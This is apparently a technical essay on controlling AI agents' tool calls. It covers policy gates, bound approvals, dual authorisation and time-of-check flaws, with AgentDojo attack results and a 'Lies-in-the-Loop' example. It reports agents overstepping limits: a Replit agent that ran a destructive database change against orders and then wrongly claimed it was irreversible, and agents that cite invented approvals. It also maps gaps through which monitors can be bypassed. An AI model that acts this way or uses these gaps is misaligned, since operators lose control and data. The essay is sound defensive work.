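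If a step falls outside Blacklight's seven families of named operations, an operator can overrule the refusal by adding the options `--unsafe --yes`. Blacklight then prints a warning after every shell command until the case closes. R-fx Networks discourages the override, which weakens the protection that named operations provide. It applies to any shell command the agent proposes, so an attacker who controls the agent has only to persuade the operator. (Emergency overrides have their own dangers, which a later section takes up.)

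Agentao can allow a call, deny it or ask a person. It first applies built-in safety checks, the limits of read-only mode and any prohibitions set for the current run. It then checks the company's own rules, then those of the current permission mode, and acts on the first match. If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person when the tool is marked as needing confirmation and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues write that unknown tools and malformed calls fail closed (the system refuses them), but a tool that Agentao has registered no longer counts as unknown. If `recycle_volume` arrived from the provider's server without the confirmation mark, and no rule covered it, the call would run. The paper includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

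Parallax passes an unmatched action to further evaluators. It first checks the action against 37 patterns for known dangerous commands and with a small classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions. Either check can block the action. If the classifier flags the action as possibly malicious but with too little confidence to block it, a separate language model decides, and can refer the action to a person. If the action matches none of the patterns and the classifier does not flag it, the action runs.

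Fokou describes all of these stages as failing closed, and any error does block the action. But Parallax allows any action it does not recognise as dangerous. Users have to download the classifier separately, and without it Parallax logs one warning and relies on the patterns alone. An unusual destructive command could then run because it matched no pattern.

### Deny-overrides, step by step

Most real policies contain both permissions and prohibitions, and some actions match both. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, settle these conflicts by deny-overrides, under which one prohibition outweighs any number of permissions. Their monitor, FORGE, intercepts tool calls and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Two rules for the operations agent might look like this:

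```
Allow(a) :- DeletesVolume(a, v), HasApproval(a).
Deny(a)  :- DeletesVolume(a, v), UsedByProduction(v).
```

The conclusion on the left follows if everything on the right is true. An approved deletion is therefore allowed, and the deletion of a volume that a production database uses is denied. When the agent calls `delete_volume` on vol-17, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It finds the message that led to the call, and waits until its record of the events behind that message is complete.
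2. It collects facts about the call, about the identity behind it and about those earlier events.
3. It applies all the rules and works out every conclusion that follows.
4. If `Deny` is among the conclusions, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.
5. If `Allow` is among them and `Deny` is not, it releases the call.
6. If it has derived neither, it applies whatever default the company has chosen.

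Suppose an engineer trusted the "staging" label and approved the deletion, but the database service reports that vol-17 is in use. FORGE derives both `Allow` and `Deny`, and step 4 blocks the call. Adding more permissions cannot undo the block. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) used a proof checker to verify this property for a similar policy language, and also to verify that rule order makes no difference. Order does matter in Agentao, where a broad permission near the top of the company's rules can override a prohibition further down.

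Deny-overrides does not protect against missing facts. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so if the database service fails to report that vol-17 is in use, `Deny` does not follow and the engineer's approval is enough. The remedy is to turn the prohibition into a condition of the permission:

```
Allow(a) :- DeletesVolume(a, v), HasApproval(a), ConfirmedUnused(v).
```

Now, if the report is missing, FORGE cannot derive `Allow` and the call reaches step 6. This helps only if step 6 denies by default; otherwise the deletion would go ahead even though its permission had failed. The call to `recycle_volume` also ends at step 6, since neither rule mentions it.

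The default is a setting in FORGE, and Sistla and colleagues end their own test policy with "default allow". Both systems formally guarantee only that the monitor will enforce the policy as written. If the policy's author forgot to prohibit an action and the default is to allow, the monitor will allow it. FORGE's guarantee also requires it to intercept every relevant action, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it misses programs that open raw network connections instead of using the usual libraries.

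### Shell tools and typed operations

A general shell tool largely defeats default deny. Once the allowlist contains `run_command`, the agent can take actions the company never considered by passing them as arguments to a permitted operation. Restricting the tool to certain commands helps little if one of them can run a script. Parallax checks the call that writes a script and the call that runs it, but Fokou acknowledges that it does not analyse the script itself.

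Tether tries to recover the missing information by observing what a command does. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It uses these records to infer a sequence of simpler actions, drawn from a set of eleven that includes reading, copying and uploading a file. If the policy permits every action in the sequence, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

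In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because it has tracked the confidential data into the report. No check on the command's text could distinguish the two uploads.

This works well for files but would protect vol-17 less. In Tether's set of actions, a request to delete a volume and a request to list volumes are both sent as data to the provider's address. A policy that lets the agent contact the provider could not allow one and refuse the other.

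Typed operations, such as `delete_scratch_volume` or Blacklight's named steps, are a more direct solution. Their arguments have a defined form, so the gate can check every field and again detect unlisted operations. However, somebody has to write an operation for each job, and the agent cannot improvise when none fits. That is manageable for Blacklight, which does one kind of work, but a coding agent needs to run programs that nobody has listed in advance. A reasonable compromise is to let a coding agent use a shell inside an isolated workspace that has no credentials and cannot reach the provider, and to require typed operations for anything outside that workspace.

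### What refusals cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. They ran each setting through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs with an attack. In all the results below, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with AgentDojo.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
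|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A tool allowlist that a model draws up for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with its authors' own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy, published in 2025 | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The FIDES policy refuses every consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text, which rules out much normal work. Palumbo and colleagues' policy instead checks whether the user asked for the effect and where the target came from. With this policy, the agent completes almost twice as many tasks and nearly as many attacks are stopped, so much of the lost work is due to crude rules. Even so, the agent fails about a quarter of the tasks it could finish without the policy. A newer model might recover from refusals better than GPT-4o.

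The same paper offers some support for this. Three much newer models ran τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, with and without FORGE. FORGE raised their average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. A refusal that includes a reason can stop an agent before it makes a mistake and show it what it left out. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

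A third test used rules that grant access, which makes it closer to default deny. Several agents each needed a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels in a US government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, as it blocked 40 attempts and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. They still got all 15 answers right, but the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59.

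Parallax's results look better, but they may overstate its performance. In its default configuration, it blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest configuration, it blocked every attack but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou improved the rules after testing had exposed gaps, so new attacks may well succeed more often. The sample of legitimate actions was also small. A system that wrongly blocked one in 20 would still have about an 8% chance of blocking none of the 50.

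These percentages are also per action, and an agent's task may need dozens of actions. If a gate wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate actions, and these errors are independent, a 20-step task has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal.

In one of Parallax's three misses, the evaluating model rated the deletion of a file in a temporary directory as low-risk. The model receives the proposed action but not the conversation behind it, so it would have little basis for blocking a request to delete a "staging" volume.

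Counting whole runs, Sistla and colleagues found that Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, missed 29 of those attacks and blocked 155 harmless runs under its default rules. Fifty of Tether's 74 false alarms involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through the whole disk, which opens secret files along with everything else. The team refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so a company that wrote its own policy would probably see more false alarms at first. Tether also cannot catch an attack that lies in the meaning of a permitted change, such as harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

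### When the policy service fails

If the policy service stops responding, a gate that fails closed refuses every action, whereas a false refusal affects only one task. Google Cloud had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025, which also took down many other companies' products.

Google's incident report traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's APIs are authorised and within their quotas. In late May, engineers had added a new quota check without proper error handling. On 12 June a policy with blank fields was added to the database Service Control uses and copied around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read the policy. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the new check after about forty. One large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover, because so many restarting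 copies of the program overloaded the database they depended on.

This was a crash, not a decision to refuse, but the result for customers was much the same. In the report, Google says it will split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails.

A company whose agents all depend on one policy service should take this seriously, since a single bad record could stop all of them. But Google's remedy does not settle what an agent's gate should do, because the check that crashed concerned quotas. If a quota check fails open, some customers exceed their allowance for an hour or two, whereas an authorisation check that fails open may let strangers read or delete customers' data. Google's wording does not distinguish between these checks, but it is hard to believe that the company meant to let unauthorised requests through.

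The harm from waiting varies just as much. If the gate cannot confirm that vol-17 is unused, the company pays for another day of storage. Stopping an agent that restarts failed servers does far more harm.

A common compromise is to let reads fail open while serious actions fail closed. This keeps much of an agent's work going, and a read destroys nothing, but reads can be serious too. The PocketOS agent could delete the volume only because it had first read a file containing a token. Another attack that got past Parallax used the command `env`, which prints a program's settings and often its passwords and tokens. The evaluating model let it through as read-only. Letting reads fail open also gives attackers a new reason to overload the policy service, since they could then get customer records.

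The compromise works better if the gate has a short list of specific reads that may run without the policy service, such as checking disk usage or server health. None of them should reveal credentials or customer data, and the list must be part of the gate's own program so that it is available during an outage. The gate still refuses by default, but with a smaller allowlist. A few serious actions, such as cancelling a stolen key, cannot wait either, and people need a separate way to carry them out. The operations agent can keep measuring disk usage and queue its request to delete vol-17. When the policy service returns, the gate should evaluate that request as if it had just arrived.

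## Proving that a request and its approval are real

Suppose the agent's request to delete vol-17 arrives with a note that the on-call engineer has approved it. In fault (b) this note was false. Checking the approval properly means answering four separate questions.

| Question | Evidence for vol-17 | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request? | The agent's own credential | An outsider poses as the agent |
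| May that sender ask for this? | The company's policy for this agent | An agent that writes reports asks to delete disks |
| Did a person approve it? | Proof that the agent could not have produced | The agent cites an invented approval |
| Does the approval cover this exact action? | A digest of the request the engineer saw | An approval for vol-18 releases vol-17 |

A request can pass some of these checks and fail others. In an example from the UT Austin lecture, an agent has permission to publish grades and a teacher's approval, but the approval no longer counts if somebody has since changed a score. Two well-known break-ins succeeded because a system treated good evidence for one check as evidence for another.

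### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves tried to move $951 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the instructions over Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. According to Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft*, the New York Fed blocked 30 of the transfers and let five through. Fortune (2016) reported that $81 million went to the Philippines, where the banks apparently lost track of it, and another $20 million was caught in Sri Lanka and returned.

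The New York Fed said in its *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) that it had no evidence of any attempt to penetrate its systems, and that Swift had "fully authenticated" the payment instructions. That was probably accurate. Swift's checks showed that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's connection to the network, but thieves were using that connection, so the checks could not show that anyone entitled to spend the bank's money wanted these payments.

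The Fed had no check of its own to confirm that a customer had approved a transfer. In a letter quoted by The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, it said its further processing steps were designed to stop it sending dollars to people or places under sanctions, not to protect customers from unauthorised transfers. The Fed seems to have followed its procedures, which relied on Swift's authentication to establish approval, though Bangladesh Bank called the affair a "major lapse" by the Fed.

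For a time afterwards, Fed staff telephoned one of two or three named Bangladesh Bank officials, whose voice samples they held. Such a call is evidence that a person approved the payment, and it bypasses the computers the thieves controlled. Voice samples would be weaker evidence now that software can imitate a voice. Fortune (2016) reported that by August 2016 the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine transfers.

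Thieves who break into a bank's systems can alter its local records so that staff don't see the false payments. Swift (2016) therefore announced daily reports drawn from its own records of each bank's messages, which it would send through a separate channel to the bank's payments and compliance teams. The reports give totals by currency, country and counterparty, and highlight large payments and new combinations of sender and recipient. They arrive after the messages have gone out, so they can only improve the chance of cancelling a payment.

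A cloud provider could send the database team a similar list of deleted volumes. This would be little use if deletions took effect immediately, but with a delay like the 48 hours Railway has introduced, the team would have time to notice vol-17 on the list and cancel its deletion, even if the agent's own log didn't record it.

### A valid signature from the wrong key

In May and June 2023, intruders whom investigators link to the Chinese government read email in the Microsoft accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They used access tokens with valid signatures from a Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. At the time of the review, Microsoft still had not been able to determine how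 the intruders obtained the key.

The report identifies several missing checks, the most serious being a check on what the key was allowed to sign. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should not have worked for company or government accounts. But Microsoft published its active consumer and enterprise keys in one place, and had not adequately updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds apart. Its mail service therefore accepted a consumer key for enterprise mail.

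The key should also have been out of use. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed the change. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

Finally, only Microsoft's identity system should have issued such tokens, and it had not issued these. Comparing the tokens in use with a record of those issued would presumably have exposed them. Instead, the US State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself. The alert relied on a mailbox access log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

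A gate that accepts signed approvals needs a record of who holds the private key for each public key it accepts, what that person may approve and when the key stops being valid. If an engineer may approve deletions only in staging, the gate must reject her approval to delete a volume that production uses, even though her signature is valid. The list of keys belongs to the trusted base, since anyone who can add a key to it can approve anything.

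### Building an approval for one deletion

An approval also has to specify what it permits. If an engineer approves "clean up the staging storage", the agent chooses the disks afterwards and nobody reviews its choice. The lecture describes an accident on Replit, a service for building software with AI, in July 2025. An agent ran a destructive change on a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, and no person had seen the exact change before it ran. (The agent then claimed that nobody could undo it, but restoring the data worked.)

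The lecture's alternative is a bound approval, which is valid only for one exact action. The process begins with an intent, a full description of the action that a program writes without carrying it out. For vol-17, the gate might prepare this:

```
{
  "operation": "delete_volume",
  "account": "company-main",
  "volume_id": "vol-17",
  "label": "staging",
  "in_use_by": "none"
}
```

The gate gets the last field from the database service. As things stand, the field would name the production database, and the engineer would have a reason to refuse whatever the label said. Suppose, though, that the company has moved the database elsewhere and the deletion is now legitimate. The approval then goes through these steps:

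1. The gate computes a digest of the intent. Every program that does this must write the fields in the same order and format, because an extra space would change the digest.
2. The engineer logs in to an approval service that the agent cannot control, reads the intent and approves it.
3. The approval service records the digest, the engineer's identity, the time, an expiry time and a nonce. A nonce is a number that the gate will accept only once, and the lecture makes it from 16 random bytes. It sets the expiry at 15 minutes.
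4. The approval service signs the whole record.
5. When the request arrives, the gate checks the signature, confirms that this engineer may approve this kind of deletion, and checks the expiry time. It computes the digest again from the request it is about to send, compares it with the approved one, and marks the nonce as used.

The signature is an addition to the lecture's code, which takes the approver's name from a logged-in session. The session name is enough if the approval record stays within programs that the agent cannot write to. But if the agent carries the record to the gate, it could forge an entire record unless a signature is required.

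| Attempt | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | The agent writes a record in the engineer's name | The signature |
| Altered action | The engineer approved vol-18, but the request names vol-17 | The digest |
| Altered approval | Somebody moves the expiry time to next week | The signature, which covers every field |
| Repeated request | The agent sends an approved request again | The nonce |
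| Wrong approver | An engineer from another team signs | The approver's identity, checked against the policy |
| Late request | The agent uses the approval the next day | The expiry time |

Repeating a payment request pays somebody twice, and repeating a deletion request can also do harm. If the engineer has restored the volume in the meantime, the second request would delete it again.

If the company runs several copies of the gate, they can ensure that each approval is used only once by sharing one record of used nonces, and by checking and marking each nonce in a single step. Otherwise two copies could receive the same approval at the same moment and both accept it. The lecture's code marks the nonce only after the other checks have passed, so a faulty request doesn't use up a good approval. The gate can delete a nonce once its approval has expired, since the expiry check will reject any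 later attempt to reuse the approval.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European law already requires something similar for online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer generally has to prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence: something they know, have or are. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

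A code that showed only that the customer was present would also work for a payment the customer never saw. For online payments, the regulation therefore requires dynamic linking, which means the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee and tie the code to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank must also protect what the customer sees while approving, because a correct code gives little protection if somebody has altered the amount on the screen.

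The regulation does not prescribe how to do this. For example, the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code need not be computed on the customer's device. A digest of the amount and payee, signed for one use, would be one way to meet the requirement.

Batches are harder. When a company pays many people at once, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. Someone asked the EBA how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. Computing a digest is easy, since it has the same length however long the file is, but nobody will read thousands of entries before approving them. The rule's wording also leaves a gap, because moving money from one listed payee to another changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A digest of every line in the file would detect the change, and an approval to delete 400 volumes should likewise cover each volume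 by name.

The regulation lets banks skip full authentication in some cases. One exemption covers online payments of up to €30, provided that earlier payments since the last full authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. This limits how far someone can avoid the check by splitting a large payment into small ones. A second exemption covers payments to payees on a trusted list, which the customer can create or change only with full authentication. A list of disks that an agent may delete without asking would need the same protection.

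### Showing the approver the real action

An engineer can still sign a bound approval for an action she has misunderstood. Many agents write the approval prompt themselves or copy its text from a web page. An attacker who controls the page can then make a harmful action look harmless. Security researchers call this attack "Lies-in-the-Loop".

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a defence for browsers in which an agent clicks buttons and fills in forms for the user. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields in the form behind it order a transfer of 5,000 to a thief. An ordinary prompt asks the user to approve "Save draft". With the card, the browser does the following:

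1. Before the agent submits anything, code outside the model reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the form.
2. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's typed instruction. If the user never mentioned them, or asked only for information, it marks the action as high-risk.
3. It displays these details in the browser's own window frame, which the web page cannot alter, with "Deny" as the default.
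4. As the form leaves the browser, it compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones, and stops the action if they differ.

The team tested this on 13 attack scenarios and 11 ordinary tasks, with several models.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

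The ordinary prompt had almost no effect. With the card, the agents still attempted the harmful action in 76% of attack trials, so the models' caution does not explain the result. A version that did not mark web text as untrusted for the model also stopped every attack, which suggests that reading the real form matters most.

In the experiment, however, a program played the user and rejected everything the card marked as high-risk. The attacks therefore failed because the card flagged the harmful actions the agents attempted or, where the page changed the recipient after approval, because the final comparison caught the change. Real users might click past the warning. The sample was also small. Irshad and colleagues report 293 trials across four conditions, of which perhaps 40 were attacks against the full card. With no successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be several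 per cent.

The card would also need a change to protect vol-17. An accurate account of the real request would include the operation, the volume and perhaps the "staging" label. It would not mention the production database, which isn't in the request, so the gate has to add that fact from the owner's record. The card's risk rule is also not enough, because it tests whether the user asked for the action. If an engineer had typed "delete vol-17", the card would require only a single tap.

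### Keeping the credential with the check

Before companies used agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the credential to make it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent separates approval from the credential. If the agent holds the credential, it can skip the review.

Their design gives the credential to a separate program, the commit adapter. Approvals go into a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not rewrite. The adapter carries out the action only if four conditions hold:

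- The task went through the approval step required on the route it actually took.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version, and with the ledger contents, that the system recorded when the task began.
- The item about to be released has the digest that the reviewer approved.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets the policy's conditions for such decisions.

Reviewers can also edit a request before approving it. The ledger then records digests of the original request, the edit and the resulting request, and the adapter accepts only the resulting request. For example, if the engineer allows the agent to delete vol-17 only after copying it, the original request stays blocked.

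If the adapter sends the deletion and loses its connection before the provider replies, it can't tell whether the deletion happened. It therefore sends the request again with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeat. If the provider doesn't support such keys, the gate should check whether the volume was deleted before anyone approves another attempt.

The evidence for Guarded Commits is limited. Its checking program correctly judged all 999 artificial task plans, some of which had a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. It also reproduced 252,386 stored digests from public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions without a mismatch. These results show that the program handles the faults planted in the plans and that the stored content is intact, but nobody tried to bypass the adapter. Guarded Commits acknowledges that coding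 tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could avoid the adapter.

The same records suggest that reusing approvals is risky. If the system had reused an earlier decision whenever the recorded context matched, it would have skipped 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72% of reviews of writing suggestions. In about 38% of the skipped writing reviews, the person had decided differently from the earlier decision. A rule that let supposedly low-risk translations skip review did worse, with disagreement in roughly 63% of the extra cases it skipped. A different decision isn't necessarily a better one, and taste matters more in writing than in storage. Even so, two requests with the same recorded context can differ in ways that matter to a person, so the engineer's approval of last month's deletion should not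 count towards this one.

### When a second approver adds evidence

Dual authorisation means that an action needs two people. The *dual authorization* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds that each person must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. Neither a second language model nor a manager who signs whatever the engineer has signed meets this definition.

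NIST recommends dual authorisation for certain privileged commands, mainly to guard against dishonest insiders. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces the guidance, suggests rotating the duty to make it harder for two people to conspire. For changes to systems, myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* says that both people must be skilled enough to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved.

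Two skilled people can still make the same honest mistake if they rely on the same information. Suppose the gate receives 100 mistaken deletion requests. Eight involve a wrong label that would mislead anyone who relied on it. In the other 92, each of the two approvers independently overlooks the mistake 5% of the time.

| Approvers | Mistaken deletions approved |
|---|---|
| One engineer who relies on the label | 12.6 |
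| Two engineers who both rely on the label | 8.2 |
| One who relies on the label, and one who checks the database service and overlooks 5% of all mistakes | 0.6 |

The second engineer who reads the label catches some of the first engineer's mistakes, but none of the eight mislabelled volumes. The storage engineer should therefore share the decision about vol-17 with somebody from the database team, who can look up what is on the disk. Ideally, the second approver should decide without seeing the first one's answer, which might influence them.

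Both approvers have to sign the same digest, or they may be approving different actions. The gate must also confirm that the signatures belong to two different people, not two accounts of one person, and that neither approver gave the agent the task. If the approval service signs for both, whoever controls that service can forge both approvals, so it is safer for each person to sign with a key on their own device.

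NIST also advises organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person's approval when safety requires an immediate response. Deleting vol-17 can wait, but somebody may have to cancel a stolen key at night, when the second person is asleep.

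## Checking again at the moment of execution

A bound approval for vol-17 may be valid for 15 minutes, and the disk can change in that time. Suppose the company really has moved the production database elsewhere. At 10:00 the database service reports that nothing is using vol-17, and the engineer approves the deletion. At 10:05 a colleague who needs space restores a customer database onto the empty disk. At 10:10 the agent sends its request. The signature is valid, the approval has not expired and the request names the right volume. Even the digest can match if the gate copies the line `"in_use_by": "none"` from the approved intent instead of querying the database service again.

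When a program tests a fact and later acts on it, security engineers call the first moment the time of check and the second the time of use. A program that wrongly assumes the fact can't change in between has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

### From file names to tool calls

Operating systems have long had this flaw. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case. A privileged program on a Unix computer checks that a file is safe to open, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker who can edit the directory points the name to a different file. The program then uses its privileges on a file it never checked.

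There are two main remedies. A program can open the file first and work through that handle, which stays with the same file even if somebody changes the name. Or it can use a single system call that checks and acts together, so that nothing can happen in between. Using a volume's permanent identifier is an example of the first remedy, since nobody can make it point to another disk. It would not have helped at 10:10, because the disk was the same and only its contents had changed.

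Agents make the gap much longer. A model may take several seconds to read one result and choose its next call, and a person may take minutes or hours to approve it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study the flaw in agents. They started with the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls, and identified by hand 56 in which a later call relies on something an earlier call read. The resulting benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, covers tasks in which a change could do harm but doesn't measure how often that happens.

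They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- A model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for pairs of tools that GPT-4o had marked as risky from their descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model answers and 14% of those the agent actually planned.
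- Fused tools ran two calls back to back, without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the flaws the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both figures omit most of the flaws. Fusing tools looks the most useful of the three, but even 0.07 seconds is long enough for another program to change a record.

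Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages, where the page can change while the model is computing its next action. Of the 14 test cases, five used real websites. Seven agents failed every case. The other three select a button by its identity instead of its position on the screen, so layout changes did not make them choose the wrong button. But they failed whenever a price changed or a one-time code expired, just as a permanent identifier fails to protect vol-17.

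The team then added a check to one of the agents that had failed every case. The check watches the page while the model plans, and stops the action if anything relevant has changed. It stopped all 14 failures in ten runs of each case, whereas a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, because browsers can't do both at once. If changes come at random, cutting a ten-second gap to 0.13 seconds prevents nearly all accidents. It protects less against an attacker who can time the change.

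### One complete and current justification

Checking later is better, but designers must also decide what to check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. The rule applies at the commit point, the last moment when the executing service can still withhold the effect. At that point, the service needs a justification with up to five parts.

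| Part | What it would mean for vol-17 |
|---|---|
| A live grant | Nobody has withdrawn the engineer's approval, and it has not expired |
| Current premises | The facts she relied on still hold, so the disk is still empty |
| Completed dependencies | Earlier steps have finished, such as a final backup |
| An exact binding | The approval covers this deletion and no other |
| An eligible path | The task that asks for the deletion is still running, and nobody has cancelled it |

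Let σ be the state of the world at the commit point and c the exact change. Let J be one justification, made up of a grant g, premises p, dependencies d, a binding b and a path e. The rule can then be written as follows:

```
Valid(J, c, σ) = Whole(J) ∧ Live(g, σ) ∧ Current(p, σ)
                 ∧ Ready(d, σ) ∧ Binds(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e, σ)

Allow(c, σ)  ⇔  ∃ J ∈ C : Valid(J, c, σ)
```

The service may make the change only if at least one justification J in the set C it has received passes every test at that moment. `Whole(J)` means that J has all the parts the policy requires, that each part comes from a source entitled to provide it, and that all the parts belong to the same justification.

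Every action needs a grant and a binding, and the company's policy determines which other parts each action needs. If the policy for deleting volumes doesn't list "the disk is empty" as a premise, the formula will be satisfied at 10:10 and the customer database will be lost.

### Why approvals must not be pooled

The requirement that all the parts belong together is easy to overlook. Santos-Grueiro illustrates it with a support ticket whose version number rises with every edit. One approver gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. After an edit, approval 4 was given at version 8 but later revoked. The agent now requests a change to the ticket at version 8.

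| Evidence | Is the grant live? | Is the premise current? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it refers to version 7 | Refuse |
| Approval 4 | No, it was revoked | Yes, it refers to version 8 | Refuse |
| Both, with each fact checked separately | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 | Refuse, but the check accepts |

The faulty check asks whether any live grant exists and then whether any current premise exists. In symbols, it puts a separate "there is" in front of each condition:

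```
(∃ J ∈ C : Live(g, σ)) ∧ (∃ J ∈ C : Current(p, σ)) ∧ …
```

Both statements are true here, yet nobody's live approval covers the ticket as it now stands.

The same thing could happen to vol-17 if its version number rises whenever somebody writes new data to it. The first engineer approved deleting the empty disk at version 7. A second engineer approved the deletion at version 8, then noticed the customer database and withdrew. A check that counts the two approvals together would allow the deletion, even though the only person who had seen the disk's current contents had decided to keep it.

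CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for applying the rule, prevents pooling by giving each justification an identifier and refusing evidence that mixes identifiers. This works only if the services that issue approvals are honest and never reuse an identifier. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check in a test, CommitGate allowed the change on pooled evidence. The tests that showed pooling were all constructed for the purpose, so there is no evidence yet of how often it happens in practice.

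Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, reached a similar rule without relying on tickets or versions. They require each action to be fully justified by a single live lease (a temporary permission), and they compare the danger of combining leases to the confused deputy problem.

If one engineer withdraws approval but another's complete approval is still current, the rule lets the deletion go ahead on that approval alone. A company that wants two people to agree must therefore write both approvals into the policy as required parts of one justification.

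### Checking and acting in one step

CommitGate checks the evidence before it sends a request, but a pass is only provisional because an approver could withdraw a moment later. The executing service has to check again and make the change in one indivisible step (an atomic operation). If one service holds both the approval and the data, it can lock them while it checks and acts. A withdrawal then either arrives before the lock and stops the change, or waits until the change is finished. Many services also accept conditional requests. With the standard HTTP `If-Match` header, for example, the service makes a change only if the record is still at a given version.

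A condition helps only if it checks the right fact. Santos-Grueiro put approvals in one service and tickets in another, and had agents request 300 ticket changes with various protections in place. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, even though the approval was revoked in some cases.

| Protection | Approval revoked before the last check | Approval revoked after that check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
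| `If-Match` on the ticket's version | Change made | Change made |
| Agent's program looks at both services again, then writes | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

The `If-Match` condition fails in both columns because the ticket had not changed. The second look fails in the last column because it is a separate step. (In CommitGate's case, the revocation came after its first check but before the approval service issued the reservation, which the next part explains.)

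Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that every change in a model of the system has a valid justification at the moment it happens. The proof assumes that no change can bypass the service and that each check and the change it permits happen in one step. It covers the model but not the Python code used in the experiments, and it does not show that the policy lists the right conditions.

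*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026), also a single-author preprint, tested later checks on a larger scale. Shu took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo and used a separate program to change the circumstances after each approval. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid and left the other 5,899 valid.

| What the system checked at execution | Invalid actions that went through |
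|---|---|
| Nothing, only an earlier check at approval | 4,403 (100%) |
| That the action was still the approved one | 2,665 (61%) |
| That permissions and other facts still held | 1,719 (39%) |
| Both | 0 |

All four versions kept every valid action. The first row's result was inevitable, because an early check cannot detect a later change. The middle rows are more informative because they show that neither half of the check can replace the other.

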